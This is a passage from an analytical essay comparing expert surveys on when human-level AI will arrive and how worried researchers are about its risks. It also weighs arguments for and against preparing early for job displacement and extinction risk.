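Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI expected AI research to be automated decades after surgery, wherever they had studied. Levermore's results suggest that this was partly because they misjudged their own work. Coding and writing, which fill much of a researcher's week, came sooner than the forecasts implied, while laundry came later.

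AI researchers may also be reconsidering how long their own work will take to automate. Among respondents who named years, the average predicted wait for automating AI research, with extreme answers trimmed, fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023, while the wait for truck driving hardly changed. But nobody seems to have asked surgeons when surgery will be automated, or compared their answers with those of AI researchers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether AI researchers' forecasts for their own job reflect vanity or inside knowledge of how hard it is.

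**Interest and reputation.** The heads of AI companies benefit from predicting early dates, while university researchers who do so risk ridicule. Both pressures could plausibly bias forecasts, but neither effect has been measured. In the 2023 survey, researchers' citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference to their HLMI dates. This is some evidence against a strong effect of professional standing, but it doesn't test the effect of owning shares. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is sound advice even if the bias turns out to be small, because outsiders can't correct for it without being able to measure it.

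**Published forecasts can be out of date.** The same review, written in early 2026, cites 2047 as the newest large survey's date for HLMI. Researchers gave those answers in October 2023. AI Impacts already had answers from 2024, which put the date five years earlier, but it didn't publish them until September 2026. The review's readers were therefore relying on opinions more than two years old. This delay can make published dates too late even when everyone reasons well. If forecasts start moving later, the delay will make published dates too early instead.

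### From short-run scores to long-run dates

Correcting the long-run dates by the size of the short-run errors may not make them more accurate. Levermore tried this on the 2016 milestones and it made them less accurate. If researchers expected everything to take one and a half times as long as it does, the correction would cut ESPAI's 18-year wait for HLMI to 12 years and move the date from 2042 to 2036. Progress was faster than forecast in all the tournament and LEAP misses, but these come almost entirely from mathematics, code and text.

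HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever tasks come last. If those are physical, such as fitting a boiler, a surprise in mathematics barely affects the date, and the 2016 respondents' record on laundry would suggest moving it later. But if machines take over AI research first, as AI Futures expects, the recent misses are in the areas that matter most and would suggest an earlier date. The scores don't show which account is right, because they don't measure how progress in one area affects the others.

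Adopting the dates of the best short-run forecasters doesn't work yet either. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no settled AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. Grace and colleagues add that respondents' dates are so far apart that most of them must be wrong, though the average could still be close.

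Short-run results are better at exposing overconfidence than at confirming a date. In 2016, ESPAI's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. That year passed without it, as anyone who had put the chance at either 10% or 1% should have expected.

The tournament will provide a sharper test in 2030, when one question asks whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A yes would favour the experts, who gave it nine times the probability, but a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, since they gave it 99% and the experts 91%. A no would also barely distinguish between forecasts of AGI in 2035 and in 2100.

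## How concern compares with dates

Over ESPAI's full history, its date for HLMI and researchers' concern have mostly moved at different times. One exception was between October 2023 and December 2024, when the date moved five years earlier and the median researcher's estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster doubled. Nobody seems to have checked whether the researchers who expect HLMI soonest are also the most worried.

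### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio, the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all 1,489 answers to the question's three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

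The doubled median exaggerates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers. If 48 of 100 researchers write 10% and the other 52 write 5%, the median is 5%. If three of the 52 switch to 10%, the median jumps to 10%. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, according to a passage from the survey paper that IFLScience quotes. Grace notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that one wording already had a median of 10% that year. So the share of researchers who gave at least 10% grew by about ten percentage points at most.

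The question also combines two outcomes that the displacement argument separates: extinction and the loss of human influence. Two researchers might both write 30%, one because she agrees with Kulveit and colleagues and expects obedient machines to leave citizens with no say, the other because he expects machines to kill everybody. A third might expect people to end up comfortable and ignored, but write 1% because she considers that far less bad than extinction. The 10% median therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think it is that people will lose their influence.

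Experts can give a high estimate of the risk and still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and AI Impacts reports that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. DailyAI reports that 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

Portfolio also gives the shares who thought particular scenarios deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years.

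| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI helps to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
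| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Inequality is the scenario in this list closest to the displacement argument, and it worried far more researchers than badly set goals did. In 2023, every scenario, including mass economic powerlessness, was of substantial or extreme concern to at least a third of respondents. Deepfakes were again the most common concern, at 86%. That share was slightly lower than before, while estimates of extinction risk rose.

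### Concern and dates did not move together

In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, compared with 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares the 2016 figure with 68% in its own survey of machine-learning researchers.

| | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median chance that HLMI turns out "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | – |
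| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 10% |
| Want more safety research | 47% | 70% | 72% |

Most of the rise in support for safety research had happened by 2021, although the HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The date then moved 18 years earlier in two years, while support stayed close to 70%. Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. If researchers were calm mainly because they thought HLMI was far off, support and risk estimates should have risen when the date moved closer.

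The comparison is rough because different people answered each time and "safety" is a broad term. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described it to respondents as including work to make AI systems more robust and trustworthy. A researcher could support more of that work just to make accounting software more accurate, without fearing that AI threatens people's lives.

Most researchers who want more safety research do not want AI to slow down. AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%. Since 72% wanted more safety research, at least 38% of respondents (72 − 34) wanted the research without the slowdown.

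Opinion may have shifted since, but comparing that result with the Cybernews poll of October 2026 can't establish a trend. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% of the 103 researchers thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech. The question was about what should happen, and the sample was small and loosely described.

### How 10% and 3% can both be right

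A larger survey, held five months before the 2024 ESPAI, seems to show that researchers hardly think about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers to an online preprint archive. The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and classified only 3.4% of the 3,718 replies as being about existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible disaster caused by advanced AI.

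| Chief worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI eventually destroys or permanently subdues humanity, probably late in the century, and also be certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. On the ESPAI form, she would write 10% for extinction and mark both deepfakes and an AI catastrophe as deserving substantial concern, since she can choose any number of scenarios. In the blank box on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, she would write "fake videos". If every researcher answered this way, ESPAI's median would be 10%, and nobody in the other survey would name existential risk.

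A sceptic could reply that she can't mean the 10%. Ten per cent of eight billion lives is 800 million, and somebody who believed in a risk that large would surely put it ahead of fake videos. On this view, people write 10% because the question prompts them to take extinction seriously, and their answers in the blank box show what they actually worry about. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objects to ESPAI on similar grounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the 2023 questions, thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and declined to take part. Grace's figures on who dropped out partway through wouldn't include anyone else who declined before answering anything.

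The sceptic is probably right that a prompt makes people think about extinction when they otherwise wouldn't. But worry is a poor measure of expected loss. People worry about what is near, vivid or part of their job, and few would name nuclear war if someone asked what worried them most this week. The open-ended question is also biased, because it records only each person's top worry. If only a small share of researchers name extinction, that doesn't show they think its probability is low.

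The 3.4% also covers only a narrow category. If we add the replies about alignment and control and those about loss of human agency, up to 8.4% of researchers named something close to the long-run fears in the AI safety literature. The true share may be lower, because O'Donovan and colleagues could give one reply up to three codes, so the categories can overlap. The categories relevant to the displacement argument are jobs, concentration of power, inequality and loss of agency, which together account for at most 15.8% of researchers. Displacement in this broad sense is therefore a more common main worry than rogue machines, but at least five in six researchers named none of these four categories.

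O'Donovan and colleagues think extreme promises and threats dominate public debate about AI, and they present their results as a corrective. They object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and say that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Their survey describes what researchers have on their minds better than ESPAI does, but it can't replace ESPAI's risk estimates because it didn't ask how likely anything was. Among their respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey.

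### Catastrophe by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much the task affects experts' answers, because it gave the same panel two tasks. Late in 2025, the researchers put 24 risks to 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, each expert estimated how severe the harm from risks in his or her own field would be by 2030. The experts also picked three top concerns from the whole list.

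Risks ranked differently by severity than by how often they were chosen as concerns. Competitive dynamics was rated among the most severe risks, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, but wasn't among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among concerns but twentieth by severity. This is partly because experts rated severity only within their fields, while everyone chose from all 24 concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may also consider things the severity scale leaves out.

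On average, the panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The mean estimate for competitive dynamics was 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), and it fell to 7% with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. The estimate for power centralisation fell less, from 18% to 11%, and the estimate for inequality and unemployment was still 11% with safeguards. The panel seems to think a race between developers is easier to make safe than a labour market, though the experts were not working from a particular set of safeguards and may have imagined different ones.

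MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts were therefore judging the danger of unsafe systems, and their 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that competition pushes workers out, which is the subject of the competitive-displacement argument. The inequality and unemployment category is closer to that argument because its definition includes automating jobs and reducing the quality of employment.

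"Catastrophic" covered disasters of very different sizes, including, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the collapse of democratic norms on a civilisational scale. If two million people lost jobs that paid $50,000 and stayed out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total, but they would make up little more than 1% of the American labor force. An expert could reasonably give a loss of that size an 11% chance while ruling out mass unemployment by 2030.

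Estimates are much lower when the threshold is stricter. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that their own figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

### Major harm before AGI

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

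If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, that makes the overall chance roughly 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack, neither of which requires machines that can do every job. The median expert on this panel doesn't expect AGI until 2050, assuming it comes this century, so someone who thinks AGI is a long way off can still expect serious harm within ten years.

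The LEAP figure of 16% by 2031 is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, which put the chance of dangerous capabilities alone causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%. LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower, so its probability should be higher. Several differences could explain the discrepancy. The Delphi scale also counted harms not measured in deaths or money, and harm that builds up slowly, whereas LEAP asked about an event. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. People who specialize in one danger are also likely to rate it highly. The LEAP question is clearer because it will be much easier to tell whether the event has happened.

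The Institute also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes, within five years, the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive. Panellists gave one set of probabilities assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. These are the median expert's answers.

| AI kills more than 10% of people | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
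| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In these forecasts, the risk this century is five times as high if AI progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one happened. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

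The experts also gave higher estimates of lost political influence when they assumed rapid progress. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay roughly the same until 2040 but, assuming rapid progress, gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. Those who expected more authoritarian states pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Kulveit and colleagues instead argue that people lose influence through lost wages and bargaining power, so these forecasts support their conclusion about influence more than their reasoning.

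### Whether people with earlier dates worry more

The LEAP answers show that experts connect speed with danger, but not that those who give the earliest dates are the most worried. A panellist can think rapid progress would be five times as dangerous as slow progress and still consider both risks tiny, while a colleague who expects slow progress may think it will go badly anyway. Seeing the two scenarios together may also have encouraged panellists to give different answers for each.

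To find out, we have to compare each person's date with that person's level of concern, which we can't do with group medians. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla, the three panelists with very different dates for HLMI, also estimate the chance of extinction. The table shows two possible sets of answers.

| | Even chance of HLMI | Risk, first version | Risk, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | In 5 years | 20% | 1% |
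| Ben | In 20 years | 10% | 10% |
| Carla | In 100 years | 1% | 20% |
| Median | In 20 years | 10% | 10% |

People who expect HLMI sooner worry more in the first version and less in the second. A report that published only the bottom row would look the same in both cases. The real totals leave the relationship almost as uncertain. If half of researchers expected HLMI before a given year and 51% put the risk at 10% or more, between 1% and 50% of the sample could be in both groups.

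From 2023 to 2024 the median date moved earlier and the median risk estimate rose. This doesn't show that the two are linked, because the researchers who changed their dates may not be the ones who changed their risk estimates.

Groups that give later dates for AI milestones can be more or less worried than other groups, depending on what they are asked about. On LEAP, superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do and give a higher chance of a major harm event, while the public expects AI to master long software tasks later than experts do and gives the lowest chance of harm. But in Pew's survey the American public was much more pessimistic than experts about jobs, and in the figures O'Donovan and colleagues compare, 28% of the British public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 9% of researchers.

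The closest thing to evidence about individual respondents comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, who asked whether AGI is inevitable. 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Few respondents in either group named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, but those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to do so (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't). Those who didn't think it inevitable were much more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%).

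People who think AGI is inevitable don't necessarily expect it soon, however. They might expect it in 2150, and O'Donovan and colleagues gave no definition of AGI. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so belief in AGI seems to go with enthusiasm as well as fear. The same might be true of early dates. The Cybernews respondents gave some of the earliest dates of any group, and nearly two thirds of them found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet almost half expected AI's long-run effect to be good, and only 29% expected it to be bad.

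AI Impacts has made the anonymised answers from 2023 public, so a proper test is possible, but no published analysis seems to compare respondents' HLMI dates with their own risk estimates. Such an analysis would need to treat the two question formats separately, or the framing effect would obscure any link. It would also be sensible to leave out the version of the extinction question that covers only the next 100 years, because a respondent who expects HLMI in 2200 has to give a low answer however dangerous she thinks HLMI would be.

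Even a clear link wouldn't show that early dates cause concern. The least worried respondents in Field's survey were the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and much of the writing that introduces those concepts also includes arguments that powerful AI is coming soon. A researcher could pick up both the concern and the early dates from the same reading.

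## Whether a distant date justifies waiting

In 2023, 30% of ESPAI respondents thought work on Russell's problem of badly specified goals was less valuable today than work on other problems in AI. The survey didn't ask them why. Several well-known people have given reasons for leaving AI's long-run dangers until later, and a good answer to one reason may not answer the others.

### Overpopulation on Mars

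Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most quoted reason for waiting in 2015. In the interview reprinted as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars may be overcrowded in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it now.

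The argument for waiting depends on two claims, that the problem is far away and that early work on it is useless. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, if a tax system takes 30 years to rebuild, the work is worth starting now even if AI won't displace people for another 50 years.

In the same interview where he made the Mars comparison, Ng called the job market the bigger worry, because machines might displace workers much faster than industrialization displaced farm workers. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports the same two opinions a year later. In 2017 Ng told Stanford Graduate School of Business that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious issue of job displacement. Quoting the Mars line as a reason to relax about lost work therefore misreads his views, at least as they were then.

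He has since changed his mind about jobs. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), a letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, he calls stories of mass unemployment irresponsible, and cites strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3%. Those figures are reassuring about today, but they don't show that he is right about the future, because hiring could hold up while machines do only part of the work and fall once they can do nearly all of it.

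Andrew Ng's opinion of the extinction risk has barely moved, but the dates he gives are now closer. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in 2023 he put the risk at roughly one in 10 million over a century, and that he was still dismissing the warnings in September 2026. In 2015 he thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. In November 2025 he wrote in The Batch that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is "still decades away or longer", and PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports much the same forecast from February 2026. These are different milestones, so he hasn't contradicted himself, but a problem a few decades away is not much like overcrowding on Mars. The comparison is also weak because nobody is spending heavily to populate Mars, whereas an investor quoted in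 Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* puts spending in the race for AGI at a trillion dollars a year.

Stuart Russell's reply is about preparation time. His 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME retells it, imagines an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office message. Russell and Allan Dafoe had already made this point in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* by asking Etzioni whether we should ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts put them more than 25 years away.

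This answers Ng's first claim but not his second, because starting early doesn't help if there is nothing useful to do. Russell no longer bases his argument on a distant date. In November 2026 he said AGI was one to four years away, according to Mint. He also called it a "fallacy" to say that new jobs will appear, because once machines do both physical and mental work, it isn't clear what third kind of work is left for people.

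### Finding problems and fixing them

Another reason to wait is that people will know more later. Ng now makes a similar argument in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He compares AI with aviation, where engineers never controlled aircraft perfectly but made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems.

Russell also uses aeroplanes as a comparison, but draws the opposite lesson. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says nobody may sell an aeroplane and put passengers in it until it meets the safety requirements, and he wants the same rule for AI systems.

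Both descriptions of aviation are accurate. Learning from failures works if each failure is small enough to survive and the people who could fix it are still in charge. Job losses mostly meet those conditions. If software puts six bookkeepers out of work, the government will see it in the benefit claims and can respond. The loss of influence meets them less well, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to respond when they complain.

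In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the important evidence will not come in time, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. His estimate is five times the median in the 2024 ESPAI, so most researchers would probably not share his urgency.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for delaying strict AI laws. He proposed that governments first require AI companies to be transparent, then use what they learn to write stricter rules. Laws are hard to undo, and he feared that very prescriptive ones would become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this plan doesn't fit his own forecast. He expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, yet California's SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, did not pass until September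 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT.

Amodei seems to have changed his position since then. Russell reads his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as a call for a barrier that developers may cross only after showing that their system is safe. Transformer's objection still applies to anyone who prefers to gather evidence first, because legislatures can use the evidence only if it arrives several years before the harm.

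### Whether the future distracts from the present

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It isn't clear whether the journal's editors would still say this, but others do. In September 2026 Ng argued that extinction scenarios could distract from practical safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*.

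The same argument predicts both present and distant harms from displacement. A present harm would be a graduate being unable to find a first job in accounts this year, and a distant one would be a government no longer needing its country's people.

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. For Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 10,800 people took part in three online experiments:

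- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The mix of questions varied by study.

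If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how far the two groups' ratings differed. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
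|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the distraction claim. The exception, in Study 2, is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Studies 1 and 3, the headlines did raise ratings on their own subject, AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

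This is good evidence of what the public worries about after reading a few headlines. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test experts or measure how anyone divides money or working hours. A funding agency with one grant left must choose between a project on biased hiring software and one on runaway AI, even if its staff care about both. The impact ratings are a little odd, since participants rated existential risks about as significant as immediate ones.

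*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

Campaigners may have a practical reason to start with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about closer harms such as lost jobs.

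The philosopher Huw Price (2024) says in *Big bang, low bar* that we shouldn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk. He points out that good regulation has to deal with both, and that people who specialise in one may waste effort the other camp could have saved them. The EU's AI Act does address both, and Constantin notes that one paragraph of it covers cyberattacks and disinformation along with loss of control over AI. She doesn't list job loss among those risks, though, and the remedies for present and future displacement overlap only in part. A tax system that relies less on wages would help with both, but retraining helps a bookkeeper only while there is other work to retrain for.

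### Why the median is the wrong number

Someone deciding when to start preparing needs to know the chance that the machines will arrive before the preparations are finished, which is different from ESPAI's 50% dates.

Suppose the treasury, which would lose the bookkeepers' income tax, needs ten years to build a tax system that doesn't depend on wages. In the 2023 survey, HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 24 years. If officials therefore wait until year 14 to start, they will have an even chance of finishing too late.

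To see what happens if they start today, we can use the exponential curve again. It puts the chance of arrival within t years at 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the median. The first row uses the 2023 median for HLMI, and the second uses the 2023 median for FAOL.

| Curve | Median | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as for all tasks | 24 years | 11% | 25% | 44% |
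| Exponential, as for all occupations | 93 years | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Gamma with shape 4 | 24 years | 0.4% | 7% | 37% |

The exponential is a simplification, but it matches the early part of the survey forecasts well. Grace and colleagues reported a forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI after four years and of FAOL after 14, and the curves give 11% and 10%. The match is worse later on, with the curve giving 92% for HLMI by 2110 and the survey 80%.

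The third row is for someone who also expects HLMI in about 24 years but thinks an early breakthrough is unlikely. She gives HLMI a 7% chance of arriving within ten years, the same as someone whose median is 93 years, so both need the same plan for the next decade despite the 69-year gap between their medians. Two people with the same median can also need quite different plans, if one thinks an early breakthrough is much more likely than the other does.

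Even if the treasury starts now, its chance of being too late is 25% based on the question about tasks and 7% based on the one about occupations. If the curves have the same shape, the 2024 medians of 18 and 74 years would raise those chances to 32% and 9%. The unexplained gap between the two questions matters in practice here because the treasury's estimated risk depends heavily on which question it uses.

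Waiting five years before starting would raise the 2023 figures from 25% to 35% for tasks and from 7% to 11% for occupations. Suppose being late would cost £100 billion, and starting now would cost £5 billion more than starting in five years, because officials must guess at details that will be clearer by then. On the tasks figures, starting now avoids an expected loss of about £10 billion, so the treasury should start now. On the occupations figures, it avoids only about £3 billion, so the treasury should wait.

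Real decisions are less clear-cut. A tax reform that is half finished when the machines arrive is still worth something, and officials could stop partway if AI progress stalled. Both milestones also concern what machines could do, so the treasury has longer than these figures suggest if firms take decades to reorganize around them, as Narayanan expects. But software could replace bookkeepers long before any machine can do every task, which would leave the treasury less time to help them.

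### How far to trust the numbers

These sums depend on the survey answers, so someone who, like O'Donovan and colleagues, doubts researchers' foresight might refuse to base a tax reform on them.

Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments have to act on somebody's guess. They guess about a technology's harms when they hurry it along and about its benefits when they regulate it. Waiting also relies on a guess that there is time, so doubt about the forecasts doesn't favor waiting over acting. Grace sees the survey results more as a reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

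Price adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers had been aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk we could safely ignore.

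Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century would roughly pass that test. But Price also asks whether people who dismiss the risk have allowed for being wrong. If Ng gave just a 1% chance that ESPAI's median of 10% is right, his overall estimate would rise to about one in 1,000 (1% of 10%), which is 10,000 times his published figure.

A familiar objection is that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That answer relies on expert estimates, so it won't persuade someone who distrusts them. His rule is also stronger for extinction than for lost wages, because a later government could at least partly compensate people for those.

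### The cost of moving too early

In his May 2026 letter, Ng gives three cases of societies acting on fears he considers baseless. Worry about nuclear accidents led countries to build too little nuclear power, worry about a "population bomb" led to harsh population policies, and worry about dietary fat led governments to promote sugary diets. These cases illustrate the harm of acting on a mistaken fear more than the harm of acting too early on a correct one.

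Early action on a correct forecast can also go badly, since the machines that eventually arrive may not be the ones the rules describe. Ng believes big AI companies encourage fear so that regulators will block free competing models. If he is right, a badly drafted safety law could concentrate wealth and control in a few firms, which is part of what the displacement argument warns about. (Ng's own company sells AI courses, so he has a commercial interest too.)

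Individuals can also act too early. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. If AI turns out to make skilled people more productive, he says, they will have missed the best time in history to build those skills. But he doesn't recommend doing nothing. He told his audience of AI researchers that the political backlash will be worse if they simply accept that AI will do much of their work and set no boundaries.

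Waiting is sometimes the better choice, depending more on the policy than on the date. A council can set up a retraining course for bookkeepers in about a year, and it will choose a better course once it knows which jobs employers are still hiring for. It therefore loses little by waiting until vacancies start to fall. A universal income funded by taxing the owners of AI would be very expensive to introduce by mistake and hard to withdraw, so a government could reasonably work out the details now and vote on it later.

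There is no good reason to delay recording which firms replace staff with software, because the records cost little and nobody can go back and collect figures for past years. Even for someone who believes the 2116 date, it also makes sense to settle early who may give orders to automated police and soldiers, because a state that no longer needs its citizens can ignore their demands for such rules.
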